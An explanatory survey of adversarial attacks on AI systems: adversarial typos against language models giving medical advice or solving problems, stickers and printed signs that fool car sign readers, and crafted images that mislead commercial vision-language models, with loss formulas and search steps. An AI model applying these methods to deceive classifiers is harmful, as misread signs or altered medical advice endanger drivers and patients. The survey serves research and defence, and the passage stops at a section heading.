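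The low figures do not guarantee safety. A strict filter also removes some harmless rewordings, and Morris and colleagues tested only single-word replacements, so their results don't show how well BERT would classify careful paraphrases of whole sentences.

How strict the filters should be depends on the attacker's goal. Morris and colleagues give the example of someone sharing a pirated document, whose readers know it has been altered and don't mind. Someone posting abuse is in a similar position. The victim has to understand the insult, but it can be misspelled, ungrammatical and obviously written to get past a classifier. The relevant figures for that attacker are the ones for typos, which people could still read.

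## Typos and stray formatting in the input of large language models

Large language models can do jobs that once needed a purpose-built classifier, such as sorting requests or judging how urgent a message is, and they usually handle misspelt text without difficulty. But a typo changes the tokens a model receives, so the model may interpret a misspelt message correctly and still answer it differently. Most studies of this problem add typos at random, so they measure how well a model handles careless typing on average rather than the worst case, in which an attacker looks for the typos that do the most damage.

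### Patient messages as a classification task

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested whether changes with no medical meaning alter the care that a language model recommends. They used GPT-4, two open models from Meta (Llama-3-70B and Llama-3-8B) and Palmyra-Med, a model built for medicine. Some of the messages were questions from cancer patients, attached to case summaries that GPT-4 had written. The others were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. After leaving out sex-specific conditions, the researchers had 61 cancer cases and 147 posts. (The paper elsewhere gives a total of 225, which does not match.)

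They made nine altered versions of each message. Two swapped or removed the patient's gender, and two changed the tone to make the patient sound unsure or dramatic. The other five changed only the form of the text:

- all capitals
- all lower case
- exclamation marks in place of full stops
- typos, which inserted or replaced letters at 3% of positions
- extra white space, which put one to three spaces or line breaks at 1.5% of positions

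A message of 600 characters would therefore get about 18 typos, or stray gaps in 9 places. This is sloppier than most people's typing.

Each model wrote its advice in free text, three times per message. Llama-3-8B then extracted a yes or no answer to each of three questions: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or get a resource such as a laboratory test. This makes the model that wrote the advice a two-class classifier for each question.

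### Why the unaltered text needs a second run

Language models normally generate words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, and at 0.7, the value used in this study, a model can give different advice on the same message twice. A changed answer is therefore not enough to show that a typo had any effect.

Imagine a crude model that recommends seeing a doctor with a probability of 90%, whatever the message says. Two runs on the same message disagree if one recommends a doctor and the other does not:

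0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%

Now suppose that typos lower the probability to 80%. The chance that a run with typos disagrees with a run on the original is:

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26%

Without a second run on the original text, a researcher would blame the typos for all 26 changes in every 100 messages, although 18 would have happened anyway. The table shows average results for 100 patients, 50 of whom need a doctor.

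| Run | Answers that differ from the first run | Patients wrongly told to stay at home | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run, original text | – | 5 | 50% |
| Second run, original text | 18 | 5 | 50% |
| Run with typos | 26 | 10 | 50% |

The typos double the number of sick patients who get the wrong advice, but accuracy stays the same because the model also correctly advises five more healthy patients to stay home. A test that reported only accuracy would therefore show no effect. Counting changed answers shows that there is an effect, but not its direction.

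### How far the recommendations moved

These are some of Gourabathina and colleagues' results on whether the patient should manage at home, averaged over the four models. They subtracted the rate of change between repeated runs on the original messages, so each figure is in percentage points above that baseline.

| Change to the message | Answers that changed | Changes towards less care | Wrong changes towards less care |
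|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra white space | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Unsure tone | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Dramatic tone | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |

The last column covers only the messages for which the researchers had a reliable answer from a clinician, about two thirds of the total, so its values can be higher than those in the column before it.

Typos made the advice less stable but did not clearly push it towards less care, since the rise of 1.0 point was within the margin of error of 2.6 points. White space and lower case did push it towards less care. Answers to the other two questions were less sensitive. Typos raised the share of answers that changed by 3.1 points for the question about seeing a clinician and by 0.9 points for the one about tests and other resources, while white space raised it by 0.9 and 0.3 points.

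The MIT News article *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, published by the researchers' university, described a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to self-manage for all nine kinds of change. In the paper, that range refers to changes of answer in either direction. Advice to stay at home increased by about 5 points on average, and the increase for typos was close to zero. Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, as in the example of the crude model.

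The paper also includes a test at temperature 0, where a model should give the same answer every time. According to the text, the researchers assumed a baseline of zero and found that 24% of recommendations changed. But the table lists 24% as the baseline and 24.8% for typos on the home-care question. Depending on which is right, typos changed either about a quarter of the answers or less than one in a hundred. The main results are better evidence because they have a measured baseline.

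### Differences between women and men

After the white-space change, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients. Under most of the nine changes, advice on whether to see a clinician also changed more often for women, and the models more often wrongly advised women against seeing one. Answers about managing at home varied more for men, even between runs on the original text, but wrong advice to stay at home was still more common for women.

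Some of the gap may exist because the men and women in these collections wrote about different problems. The researchers also removed the gender markers and asked each model to guess the patient's gender. The best model was right only 55% of the time, yet similar gaps appeared between the patients a model took for women and those it took for men. Since the guesses were barely better than a coin toss, these gaps probably reflect the content or style of the messages more than the patients' actual gender.

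### Diagnosis, and comparisons with people

Accuracy fell when the models had to name a disease. Gourabathina and colleagues used 1,333 cases, mostly from medical examination questions, with diagnoses that clinicians had confirmed. Typos lowered accuracy by 7.0% when the model read the full case description and by 6.5% when it received the information over several turns of conversation. White space lowered it by 8.7% and 9.1%, respectively. The researchers concluded that conversation makes the problem worse, but the average loss over all the changes was nearly the same in both settings, at 7.5% and 7.6%. The difference between these results and those for the patient messages, where accuracy held steady, is larger, but the messages involved a different task.

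Two follow-up studies added human readers but focused mainly on gender and tone instead of typos. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) gave the same altered cases to language models and 36 medical students, and found that changes in gender and style affected the models' choices more than the students'. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared models with practising physicians on more than 6,000 scenarios and again found the models more sensitive than the humans.

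The two patient-message studies differ on the direction of the effect. In the 2025 study the altered messages led to less care, while in the 2026 study they made the models recommend more unnecessary care. The 2026 result is consistent with the 2025 paper, which claims only that answers change, not that a given alteration reliably pushes them one way. A patient or an attacker therefore could not rely on a specific edit to produce the recommendation they wanted.

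### Choosing the typos that do most damage

Testing a model with random typos understates what an attacker can do. Suppose 2% of the possible typos in a question would make the model answer wrongly. One random typo then has a 2% chance of causing an error, but an attacker who can try 100 different typos has a chance of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%, of finding at least one that does.

Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, built a white-box search for such typos. It has three steps:

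1. **Find the influential words.** The search computes the gradient of the loss on a fixed sentence in which the model declines to answer. This sentence stands in for a wrong answer because it suits any question.
2. **Try typing slips in those words.** Each candidate hits a neighbouring key, doubles a letter, drops a letter or adds a space.
3. **Keep the candidate that makes the refusal most likely,** then repeat for the next edit.

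The researchers applied the search to benchmarks including GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on general knowledge). For the larger and commercial models, they reused typos chosen against Mistral-7B, a small open model. The table shows the percentage of questions the models answered correctly for each number of edits.

| Model | Typos chosen against | Questions | 0 edits | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
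|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | itself | Mathematics | 27.3 | 21.8 | 19.7 | 14.7 | 10.6 |
| Mistral-7B | itself | Mathematics | 43.7 | 38.6 | 35.4 | 27.1 | 19.2 |
| Mistral-7B | itself | Multiple choice | 54.6 | 51.1 | 49.3 | 44.8 | 42.7 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | Mistral-7B | Mathematics | 68.5 | 66.7 | 62.8 | 57.9 | 53.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | Mistral-7B | Mathematics | 72 | 68 | 66 | 62 | 58 |
| GPT-4 | Mistral-7B | Mathematics | 88 | 87 | 86 | 84 | 81 |
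| GPT-4 | Mistral-7B | Multiple choice | 86 | 85 | 84 | 84 | 82 |

Typos chosen by a search lowered scores much more than random ones. Mistral-7B scored 4.5 points lower on the mathematics problems with four random typos and 16.6 points lower with four chosen ones. Gemma-7B, a small Google model, scored 0.4 points higher with the random typos but 10.1 points lower with the chosen ones. Extra spaces were the most common edit in the search results, so stray formatting can lower scores even when every letter is correct.

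Gan and colleagues interpret GPT-4's small losses as a sign of near-human comprehension that typos hardly affect. The test does not support so strong a conclusion, because it used typos found by attacking a much weaker model and did not search for those that would hurt GPT-4 most. The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 results also come from samples of only 100 questions. However, the researchers ran each test three times, and GPT-4's mathematics scores varied by less than a point between runs, so its loss of 7 points at eight edits is not just run-to-run variation.

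Repeat runs matter even more when an attacker chooses typos by looking at the model's answers. If the model answers the original question wrongly one time in ten, an attacker who submits 100 misspelt versions will find about ten that appear to work, even if the typos have no effect. A fair test reruns the chosen version and the original several times. Gan and colleagues' search largely avoids this problem because it compares losses, which involve no random choice of words.

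### Different kinds of random typo

Even the average effect of typos depends on how the researcher makes them. For *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that imitates human typos, using each language's keyboard layout and leaving numbers unchanged. They compared it with a simpler program that ignores the layout. With typos equal to 40% of the number of words, a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 solved 42.7% of mathematics problems under the realistic typos and 26.0% under the simpler ones. English-speaking judges also found the realistic typos more natural. The researchers suggest that models perform better with realistic typos because similar ones occur in their training text.

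The effect of typos also depends on the task. With one typo for every ten words, models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family were nearly as accurate as before at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their score on multiple-choice questions about a passage fell from just over 50% to about 45%. Performance in mathematics worsened more as the typos increased, which the researchers attribute to errors disrupting several steps of reasoning.

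Typos can also do harm in the simpler task of sorting short requests. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, a July 2026 comparison of 41 models on 500 requests of the kind people make to a digital assistant, reports that typos lowered accuracy more than any other change tested. Swapping neighbouring words lowered accuracy by 2.2 points on average, and converting the text to lower case had no measurable effect. Lower case did change the advice given to patients, but those figures count changed answers, whereas the 2026 figures are drops in accuracy.

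### Larger and newer models

Typos often lower the scores of larger models less than those of smaller ones, but not always. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, one typo per ten words reduced the average score of the smallest Gemma 3 model by 9.9% and that of the largest, with 12 billion parameters, by 3.7%. For Qwen3, the losses were 5.7%, 8.2% and 5.7% from smallest to largest, so size made no consistent difference. *LANTERN* (2026), a study of small open models, found no clear link between size and robustness either. Some of its models scored higher on noisy questions than on clean ones, so small differences in either direction may be due to chance.

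Newer models are not reliably more robust. On the digital-assistant requests, Qwen2-7B had the highest accuracy on clean text, 71.8%, but typos lowered its accuracy by nearly nine times as much as they lowered that of its successor of the same size, Qwen2.5-7B. This comparison used a single random set of typos, but a difference this large is unlikely to be only luck if Qwen2-7B lost more than a few percentage points.

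GPT-5.4, the most recent OpenAI model in these studies, lost more accuracy to keyboard typos than the older GPT-4o. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, keyboard typos reduced its accuracy by an average of 14.7 points, about 1.6 times the loss with reasoning off and 1.8 times GPT-4o's loss. Those ratios imply losses of roughly 9 and 8 points. The largest drop from keyboard typos, 23 points, was on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text.

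The paper's explanation is that a long chain of reasoning carries an early misreading forward instead of correcting it. This is plausible, but the comparison with GPT-4o uses only 100 questions per test for that model, so each answer changes its score by a full percentage point. The typos were also random, so these figures don't show how far a determined attacker could reduce GPT-5.4's accuracy. None of these studies tests typos on the leading models of late 2026, and the mixed results for earlier generations give no good reason to assume the problem has gone away.

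## Altered traffic signs and production cars

An attacker who wants a car to misread a road sign can change the sign's surface but not the pixels that reach the car's classifier, and the car's moving camera photographs the sign from many positions. Researchers showed in 2016 that some adversarial examples still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed, in 2017 that stickers on a stop sign could fool a research classifier, and in 2019 that altered signs could fool the sign reader of a real car. A broader study of production cars, first posted in 2024, found far lower success rates than the earlier work had suggested.

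### Printing and photographing an altered image

Kurakin and colleagues printed ordinary and altered ImageNet photographs on an office printer, photographed the pages with a handheld phone, cropped the pictures from the photos and classified them with Inception v3. They used normal indoor light and pointed the camera roughly straight at the page. They had full access to the network when they made the alterations, but did nothing to make them withstand printing or photographing.

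They measured the damage with a destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial examples that the network labels correctly again after the change of medium. If 50 altered files fool the network and it labels the photographs of 20 of them correctly, the destruction rate is 40%. These are the results for 102 randomly chosen images per attack, with a budget of 16 brightness levels:

| Attack | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on photos of altered images | Accuracy on photos of unaltered images | Destruction rate |
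|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative method | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Iterative, aimed at the least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

The attack that was most effective on the image files was the least effective once the images were printed and photographed. Attacks with many steps find finer patterns, which printing and photography blur, while FGSM's cruder pattern mostly survives. But at a budget of 2 levels, even FGSM had a destruction rate of 61.1%. With about 100 images per row, the margin of error is nearly 10 points, so the last attack's 11-point drop on the photographs is barely distinguishable from chance.

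When Kurakin and colleagues kept only images that the network misclassified with at least 80% confidence, the basic iterative method did worse, and its destruction rate rose from 40.4% to 60.0%. They suggest that iterative attacks reach high confidence through delicate combinations of pixel values that are lost when the image is photographed. In separate tests on image files, changing the brightness and contrast had little effect on the attacks, but blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80% or 90% of the iterative examples.

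*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reports a repeat of the 2016 experiment in which printing destroyed plain FGSM and PGD perturbations at budgets of 2 to 16 levels, and the network classified the photographed images correctly. When the attack computed its loss from the network's predictions on the photographs, accuracy fell to zero in many cases. The repeat used only six images, too few to overturn the earlier result, but it suggests that an unadapted perturbation may not survive a different printer and camera.

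### What a physical attack must survive

A road sign is a harder target than a sheet of paper on a desk. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, list the obstacles:

- The distance and angle between camera and sign change continuously as the car moves.
- Light and weather vary, and there may be dirt on the lens or the sign.
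- The attacker controls the sign but not the background, while most digital attacks alter the whole image.
- A change that is too faint may not register on the camera's sensor.
- A printer cannot reproduce every colour, and it reproduces others inaccurately.

The usual answer to the first two problems is to optimise one alteration over many views at once. Anish Athalye and others introduced this method in 2017 as expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker chooses a set of transformations t, such as rotating, shrinking or darkening the picture, and looks for the alteration δ that minimises:

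average over t of J(θ, t(x + δ), y_target)

Suppose an attacker compares two designs from three simulated views. The first gives the wrong class a probability of 0.99 from straight ahead but only 0.02 from either side, so its losses are 0.01, 3.91 and 3.91, averaging 2.61. The second gives the wrong class a probability of 0.60 from every view, so its average loss is 0.51. An attacker who considered only the frontal image would choose the first design, while one using EOT, which minimises the average loss, would choose the second. The same averaging later helped defeat defences that randomly changed the image.

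*Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023) defines an adversarial patch as a perturbation confined to a specified region of the image, so the attacker doesn't need to alter the background. The changes inside this region aren't limited to a small L∞ budget and can be large and visible enough for a camera to pick up. The attacker relies on people ignoring the patch or not recognizing it as an attack.

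### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues combined these ideas in a method called Robust Physical Perturbations. They thought that simulated transformations alone would miss some physical effects, so they also used real photographs of signs from different distances and angles and in different light. A mask M, which is 1 where a sticker may go and 0 elsewhere, confined the changes to part of the sign. The search minimised:

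λ‖M·δ‖ + printing penalty + average over views of J(θ, view with M·δ applied, y_target)

The first term limits the size of the change. The printing penalty multiplies together the distances between a sticker colour and each colour the printer can produce, so it is zero when the sticker colour exactly matches a printable one. The researchers placed the mask by first running the search over the whole sign, with a penalty that favours a few concentrated changes, and then putting the stickers where those changes appeared. They shaped some of the stickers like graffiti, which drivers are used to ignoring.

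The researchers tested two classifiers they had built. One recognised 17 kinds of US sign and was 91% accurate on ordinary test images. The other was trained mostly on German signs and was 95.7% accurate. For the stationary tests, the researchers photographed the stop sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, at distances of 5 to 40 feet. For the drive-by tests, they fixed a smartphone to a car, drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame. An attack counted as successful only if the classifier gave the chosen wrong label, which was a speed limit of 45 for the US classifier and 80 for the German one.

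| Alteration | Classifier | Success, standing | Success, drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster covering the whole sign | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers in an abstract pattern | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers shaped like graffiti | US signs | 66.7% | not given |
| Stickers in an abstract pattern | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

Both classifiers read the unaltered sign correctly in these tests, so the alterations caused the errors. But 15 successes out of 15 are compatible with a true success rate of about 80%, and some of the successes were narrow. From 5 feet away at a 45-degree angle, the US classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 0.37 and "Stop" 0.31.

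Eykholt and colleagues also made the attack easier by using full access to the weights and cropping the sign out of each picture by hand. When they used a partly random crop, the abstract stickers' success at producing the intended label fell to 70% against the US classifier and 60% against the German one, although the classifiers still mislabeled the sign in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively.

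A car has to find a sign before it can classify it, and the cropping skipped this step. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised this objection. As Pavlitska and colleagues recount, it tested two general object detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, which withstood the attacks known at the time. The same group soon fooled a detector, but in real scenes this took large, visible changes to the sign. Eykholt's group adapted its sticker attack to YOLO, and another team used EOT against Faster R-CNN. By 2018 the dispute was mostly about how conspicuous an attack had to be, but all the detectors tested were still research models.

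### The sign reader of a real car

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues tested altered signs on a production car. They worked in the automotive security unit of Harman International, a supplier of car electronics. They could see only the sign reader's final output, not its weights or design. They chose speed limit signs because most commercial systems at the time could not read any others.

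The researchers trained their own classifiers on German speed signs and altered signs to fool them, expecting fewer than 5% of the results to transfer to the car's classifier. Printing hundreds of full-size signs to find the few that worked would have been slow and expensive, so they first tested about 1,500 altered signs on a television. They photographed the screen from different distances and angles and gave the photographs to a second classifier, which they had not used to make the signs. About 100 signs fooled it from more than 90% of the positions where it could read the original. The researchers then picked a smaller set by eye, favouring a range of faint and strong alterations.

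The alterations used only shades of grey, because a speck of colour stands out on a black and white sign even when its L2 norm is small. The grey blotches could pass for wear or sun damage.

On a test track in the Negev desert, the team drove past the printed signs at 30 to 70 km/h and recorded the sign reader's output from the car's internal data network. About 40% of the altered signs fooled it, on almost every lap. The 40% is a share of the signs that had survived two rounds of selection, not of the 1,500 original designs. It also includes cases in which the sign reader unexpectedly froze for about a minute. Morgulis and colleagues counted a freeze as a success because it disabled the system, and counted no reaction as a failure because ignoring a suspicious sign is reasonable. Counting no reaction as a failure makes the figure more conservative, since a driver who relies on the display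 would still miss the speed limit.

The result shows that a patient attacker without inside knowledge could find printed signs that one car misread reliably. It provides little evidence about other cars or about stickers on existing road signs.

### A test across production cars

Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, tested the sign recognition systems of cars on sale to the public against attacks from earlier academic papers. They posted their paper, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, in September 2024 and presented it at NDSS, a computer-security conference, in 2025. The tests used stop signs and speed limit signs, and the attacks tried either to hide a real sign from the car or to make the car report a sign that was not there.

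An existing attack succeeded 100% of the time against certain functions of certain systems. That success did not carry over to the other systems, and the overall success rate was much lower than the researchers had expected. Drivers therefore cannot assume that a commercial system resists these attacks, even though a sticker that works on one make may not work on another.

The university's announcement (UC Irvine, 2025) gives a stronger impression, emphasising the low cost and ease of the attacks and describing sign readers that either missed real signs or detected nonexistent ones, which could lead to dangerous driving. This is compatible with the 100% results, but the headline does not suggest that the main surprise was how often the attacks failed. The announcement also presents the sticker demonstration as a first. Morgulis and colleagues had fooled a production car six years earlier,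 though with whole printed signs.

### Why a remembered sign is hard to hide

The Irvine researchers describe one design feature of commercial sign readers, which they call spatial memorisation, as a potential major factor in the low overall rate. They found that it is common in these systems. Once the system has recognised a sign, it keeps displaying it, even if the classifier inside the system fails to find the sign in later images. This is sensible because a lorry may block the camera's view of a speed limit that still applies.

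Memorisation makes it harder to hide a real sign and easier to fake one, because a single reading puts a sign on the display and keeps it there. An attacker hiding a sign must therefore fool the classifier at every point of the approach, while an attacker faking one needs only a single wrong reading.

Earlier papers mostly reported the share of images or video frames in which the attack worked, a figure that leaves out the memory. The Irvine researchers therefore designed new measures that model mathematically how memorisation affects success at the level of the whole system. A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that the system examines n images of a sign as the car approaches, that the attack works on each with probability p, and that the images are independent:

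- hiding succeeds with probability pⁿ
- faking succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With ten images, the results are:

| Success on a single image | Success at hiding a sign | Success at faking a sign |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | under 0.1% | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 90% | over 99.9% |

The old measure overstates the success of attacks that hide signs and understates the success of attacks that fake them. An attack that hides a sign in 90% of images fails on about two approaches in three, while one that fakes a sign in 10% of images usually succeeds. Real video frames resemble each other, so their results are not independent and the gap between single-image and system-level rates is narrower. In the extreme case, where an attack works on all ten images or none, both system-level rates equal the single-image rate.

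The effect of the 2017 stickers depends heavily on how the car uses its readings. Eykholt and colleagues assumed that a car would take a simple majority vote over several frames. If each frame independently has an 84.8% chance of reading "Speed Limit 45", the wrong sign wins a vote over five frames about 97% of the time. With the same classifier and stickers, if the car instead remembers any stop sign it recognises, and every frame in which the attack fails reads "Stop", the attacker hides the stop sign on only 44% of approaches.

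The measures also changed the ranking of published attacks. The Irvine researchers used them to re-examine existing attacks, and several of their seven observations contradicted claims in the original papers. This criticism applies less to Morgulis and colleagues' result, because they recorded what the car finally reported, after any memory had taken effect.

A carmaker could make signs harder to fake by requiring more than one recognition before the system displays a sign, but this would also make them easier to hide. For example, requiring three recognitions in ten images, rather than one, would cut the success rate of an attack that fakes a sign in 10% of images from 65% to 7%. But it would raise the success rate of an attack that hides a sign in 90% of images from 35% to 93%. No threshold protects against both, so the choice depends on whether a missed sign or a phantom one does more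 harm. A missed stop sign can send a car into a junction, while a phantom one can make it brake in fast traffic.

### Fake signs that look like advertisements

The most successful follow-up on production cars, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), concentrated on faking signs. Its method, DiffSign, makes patterns that people take for a logo or graffiti but that a sign recognition system classifies as a particular sign. An attacker could put such a pattern on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van without touching any road sign.

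DiffSign starts from a text-to-image model, which generates pictures from a written description, and steers it towards pictures that a sign detector recognises. Earlier attacks that adjusted individual pixels produced noisy patterns that looked odd and transferred poorly. Another earlier attack used a text-to-image model, and its pictures looked natural, but often because they still contained the word "STOP" or a number. In a user study, 68% of participants identified its pictures as ordinary traffic signs, although the attack is meant to produce pictures that people don't recognise as signs. DiffSign adds a penalty to keep such features out.

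DiffSign succeeded 83.3% of the time on average across tests with different distances, angles, lighting and sign types. Ma and colleagues report a 97% success rate on the commercial sign readers of two leading car brands, using two types of sign in various positions. This is far higher than the overall result of the 2024 study, which may be because DiffSign's patterns transfer better between models and the attack only has to fake a sign. Faking a sign is easier than hiding one when the system keeps detected signs in memory. The result covers two brands and does not show that anyone can reliably hide a real stop sign.

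The effect of a misread sign also depends on how the car responds, and many sign readers only inform the driver. Ma and colleagues separately tested the consequences for automated driving on an evaluation platform for whole driving systems. DiffSign caused unnecessary emergency stops in every run, while the older attacks caused none.

### Defences designed for signs

Two defences from 2026 are aimed at patches on signs, and their designers tested both on research classifiers instead of a car's own system.

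PatchCleanser, an existing defense against adversarial patches, offers a mathematical guarantee. It covers parts of the image with one and then two masks and runs the classifier on each masked version. The masks are placed so that at least one completely covers any patch of a given size, wherever it is. If the classifier gives the correct label for every pair of masks, no patch of that size can change the final answer. The method works poorly on traffic signs because a mask large enough to hide a patch can also hide the digits of a speed limit. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports that PatchCleanser could guarantee the right answer for only 1.7% to 4.8% of images in a standard German collection. Training the classifier on masked signs raised this to between 53.5% and 60.0%. Accuracy against actual patches rose less, from about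 74% to between 80.9% and 85.7%. The guarantee does not apply to patches larger than the size the masks were designed to cover.

The second defence trains small classifiers with the help of a vision-language model, which handles both pictures and text. For *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the researchers stuck two printed bars on a real speed limit sign, covering about 19% of its surface, and photographed it from four distances. Four ordinary classifiers read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and the defended versions in 12. This is a small sample from a single sign, and the longest distance was under 5 metres, much closer than a driver would want the sign to be recognised. The researchers also prepared the bars using fixed models, not the defended classifiers. They leave attacks with direct access to the network to future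 work, although such attacks defeated most of the image defences of 2018.

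## Altered images shown to commercial vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and replies in text. It works as a classifier if the user tells it to reply with only a category name, as *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) did when it tested several models on CIFAR-10. More often the model replies with a free description, which gives the attacker many more wrong answers to aim for and makes it harder to decide whether an attack worked.

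### From pixels to an answer

Most of these models have three parts, as Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, explain:

1. **An image encoder** cuts the picture into small square patches and turns them into embeddings.
2. **A projection** converts these embeddings into the form that the language model uses for word tokens.
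3. **A language model** reads the image tokens and the text tokens as one sequence and writes the answer.

The language model receives only the image encoder's output, not the pixels. The encoder is an ordinary neural network with an input gradient, and pixels, unlike letters, can be changed by tiny amounts. An attacker can therefore use a faint perturbation to change an image's embedding greatly, and the language model then describes something that is not in the image.

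Developers often build on an existing encoder instead of training a new one. CLIP, a family of encoders trained to match pictures with text, is a common choice. According to *Grounding-Driven Attack*, the open models LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use the same CLIP encoder, while Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Kimi-VL each use a different one. The companies behind the leading commercial models do not publish which encoders their models use.

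### A red light and the answer "go"

In January 2026, NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* demonstrated a white-box attack on PaliGemma 2, an open model that combines the SigLIP encoder with the Gemma 2 language model. The attacker could change the picture, which showed a red traffic light, but not the question, "should I stop or go?" PaliGemma 2 answered "stop" when shown the unaltered picture.

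The model always picks the token with the highest score, so the attack needs to compare only two scores:

loss = −(score of "go" − score of "stop")

PGD lowers this loss by following its gradient back through the language model, the projection and the encoder to the pixels. The whole run took 20 steps:

| Step | Score of "stop" | Score of "go" | Likelier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.1 | 11.8 | "stop", 3.7 times as likely |
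| 8 | 9.1 | 13.3 | "go", 66 times as likely |
| 20 | 5.6 | 13.7 | "go", about 3,400 times as likely |

Most of the change came from suppressing the right answer, "stop". Its score fell by 7.6 between steps 4 and 20, while the score of "go" rose by 1.9.

The attack worked just as well with "eject" in place of "go". A classifier with only the classes "stop" and "go" can make just one mistake on a red light, but a language model can begin its answer with any token in its vocabulary. A program that acts on the answer may have no rule for "eject", and NVIDIA advises developers to check how the rest of the system handles unexpected outputs.

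In a second version, the attacker could alter only a white square in the picture, to imitate a sticker. This patch had to be placed with pixel-perfect accuracy, and NVIDIA considers it unlikely to work on a real street unless the attacker optimises it over many simulated views, as the makers of altered road signs did. A patch may be more practical on a screen, because someone who places a banner advertisement controls part of the screenshot that an AI agent reads. If no person is watching, the patch can be easy to see.

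The demonstration used one picture, one question and a small model with public weights, so it gives no success rate. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test of patches, run in a driving simulator without using gradients. All three driving models tested were severely vulnerable, and the errors persisted over many frames.

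### Preparing a picture on open encoders

Nobody outside the company that owns a commercial model can compute its gradients. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced M-Attack, which uses open image encoders as substitutes. The attacker picks a source picture, such as a dog, and a target picture, such as a child eating cake. M-Attack then alters the dog picture until the open encoders give it nearly the same embedding as the cake picture. If the commercial model's encoder represents pictures in a similar way, the model will describe the altered picture as a child eating cake.

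The search looks for the perturbation δ that maximises:

average over encoders f of cos(f(crop of x + δ), f(crop of target)), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value

Here cos is the cosine similarity between two embeddings. The attack needs no language model and no queries to the target.

Using several encoders helps because a perturbation that works on all of them is less likely to exploit one encoder's quirks and more likely to rely on features that other encoders share. Encoders with small patches also contribute fine detail, and those with large patches contribute overall shape. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), a study of agents that must keep to a price limit, pictures made on one of two open models fooled GPT-4o 13% or 16% of the time, depending on the model, and pictures made on both fooled it 41% of the time. Adding more models raised this only to 45%. The study presents these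 figures as descriptive and rounded.

The crops address a different weakness, which Li and colleagues found when they examined failed pictures from earlier attacks. The perturbations were spread almost evenly over the image, without recognisable detail, and about a fifth of the commercial models' replies to these pictures were vague, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". M-Attack takes a new random crop of the altered picture at every step and enlarges it to full size before encoding it, so each region has to carry some of the target's content by itself. Matching whole pictures produced the highest similarity on the open encoders but the lowest success on the commercial models, so a perturbation can evidently fit the open encoders too closely to work well on other models.

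Cropping has a cost, which Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, measured. The encoder cuts every picture along a fixed grid, so even a tiny shift of the crop changes what each patch contains. Gradients from two successive crops were almost at right angles, although the crops overlapped heavily, and much of each step undid or ignored the one before. Their successor, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradient over K crops at each step. If σ² is the variance of the gradient from one crop and ρ the average correlation between the crops' errors, the variance of the average is at most:

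σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K)·ρσ²

Using ten crops reduces the variance to a tenth of its original value if their errors are uncorrelated, but only to 0.28 if the errors have a correlation of 0.2. In the bigger-variance case, more crops would help little. M-Attack-V2 also aims at several pictures that resemble the target, which gives the search a steadier goal than random pieces of a single picture.

### Deciding whether a description is wrong enough

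Researchers have to judge how far a free description matches the target picture, and these studies mostly use two methods.

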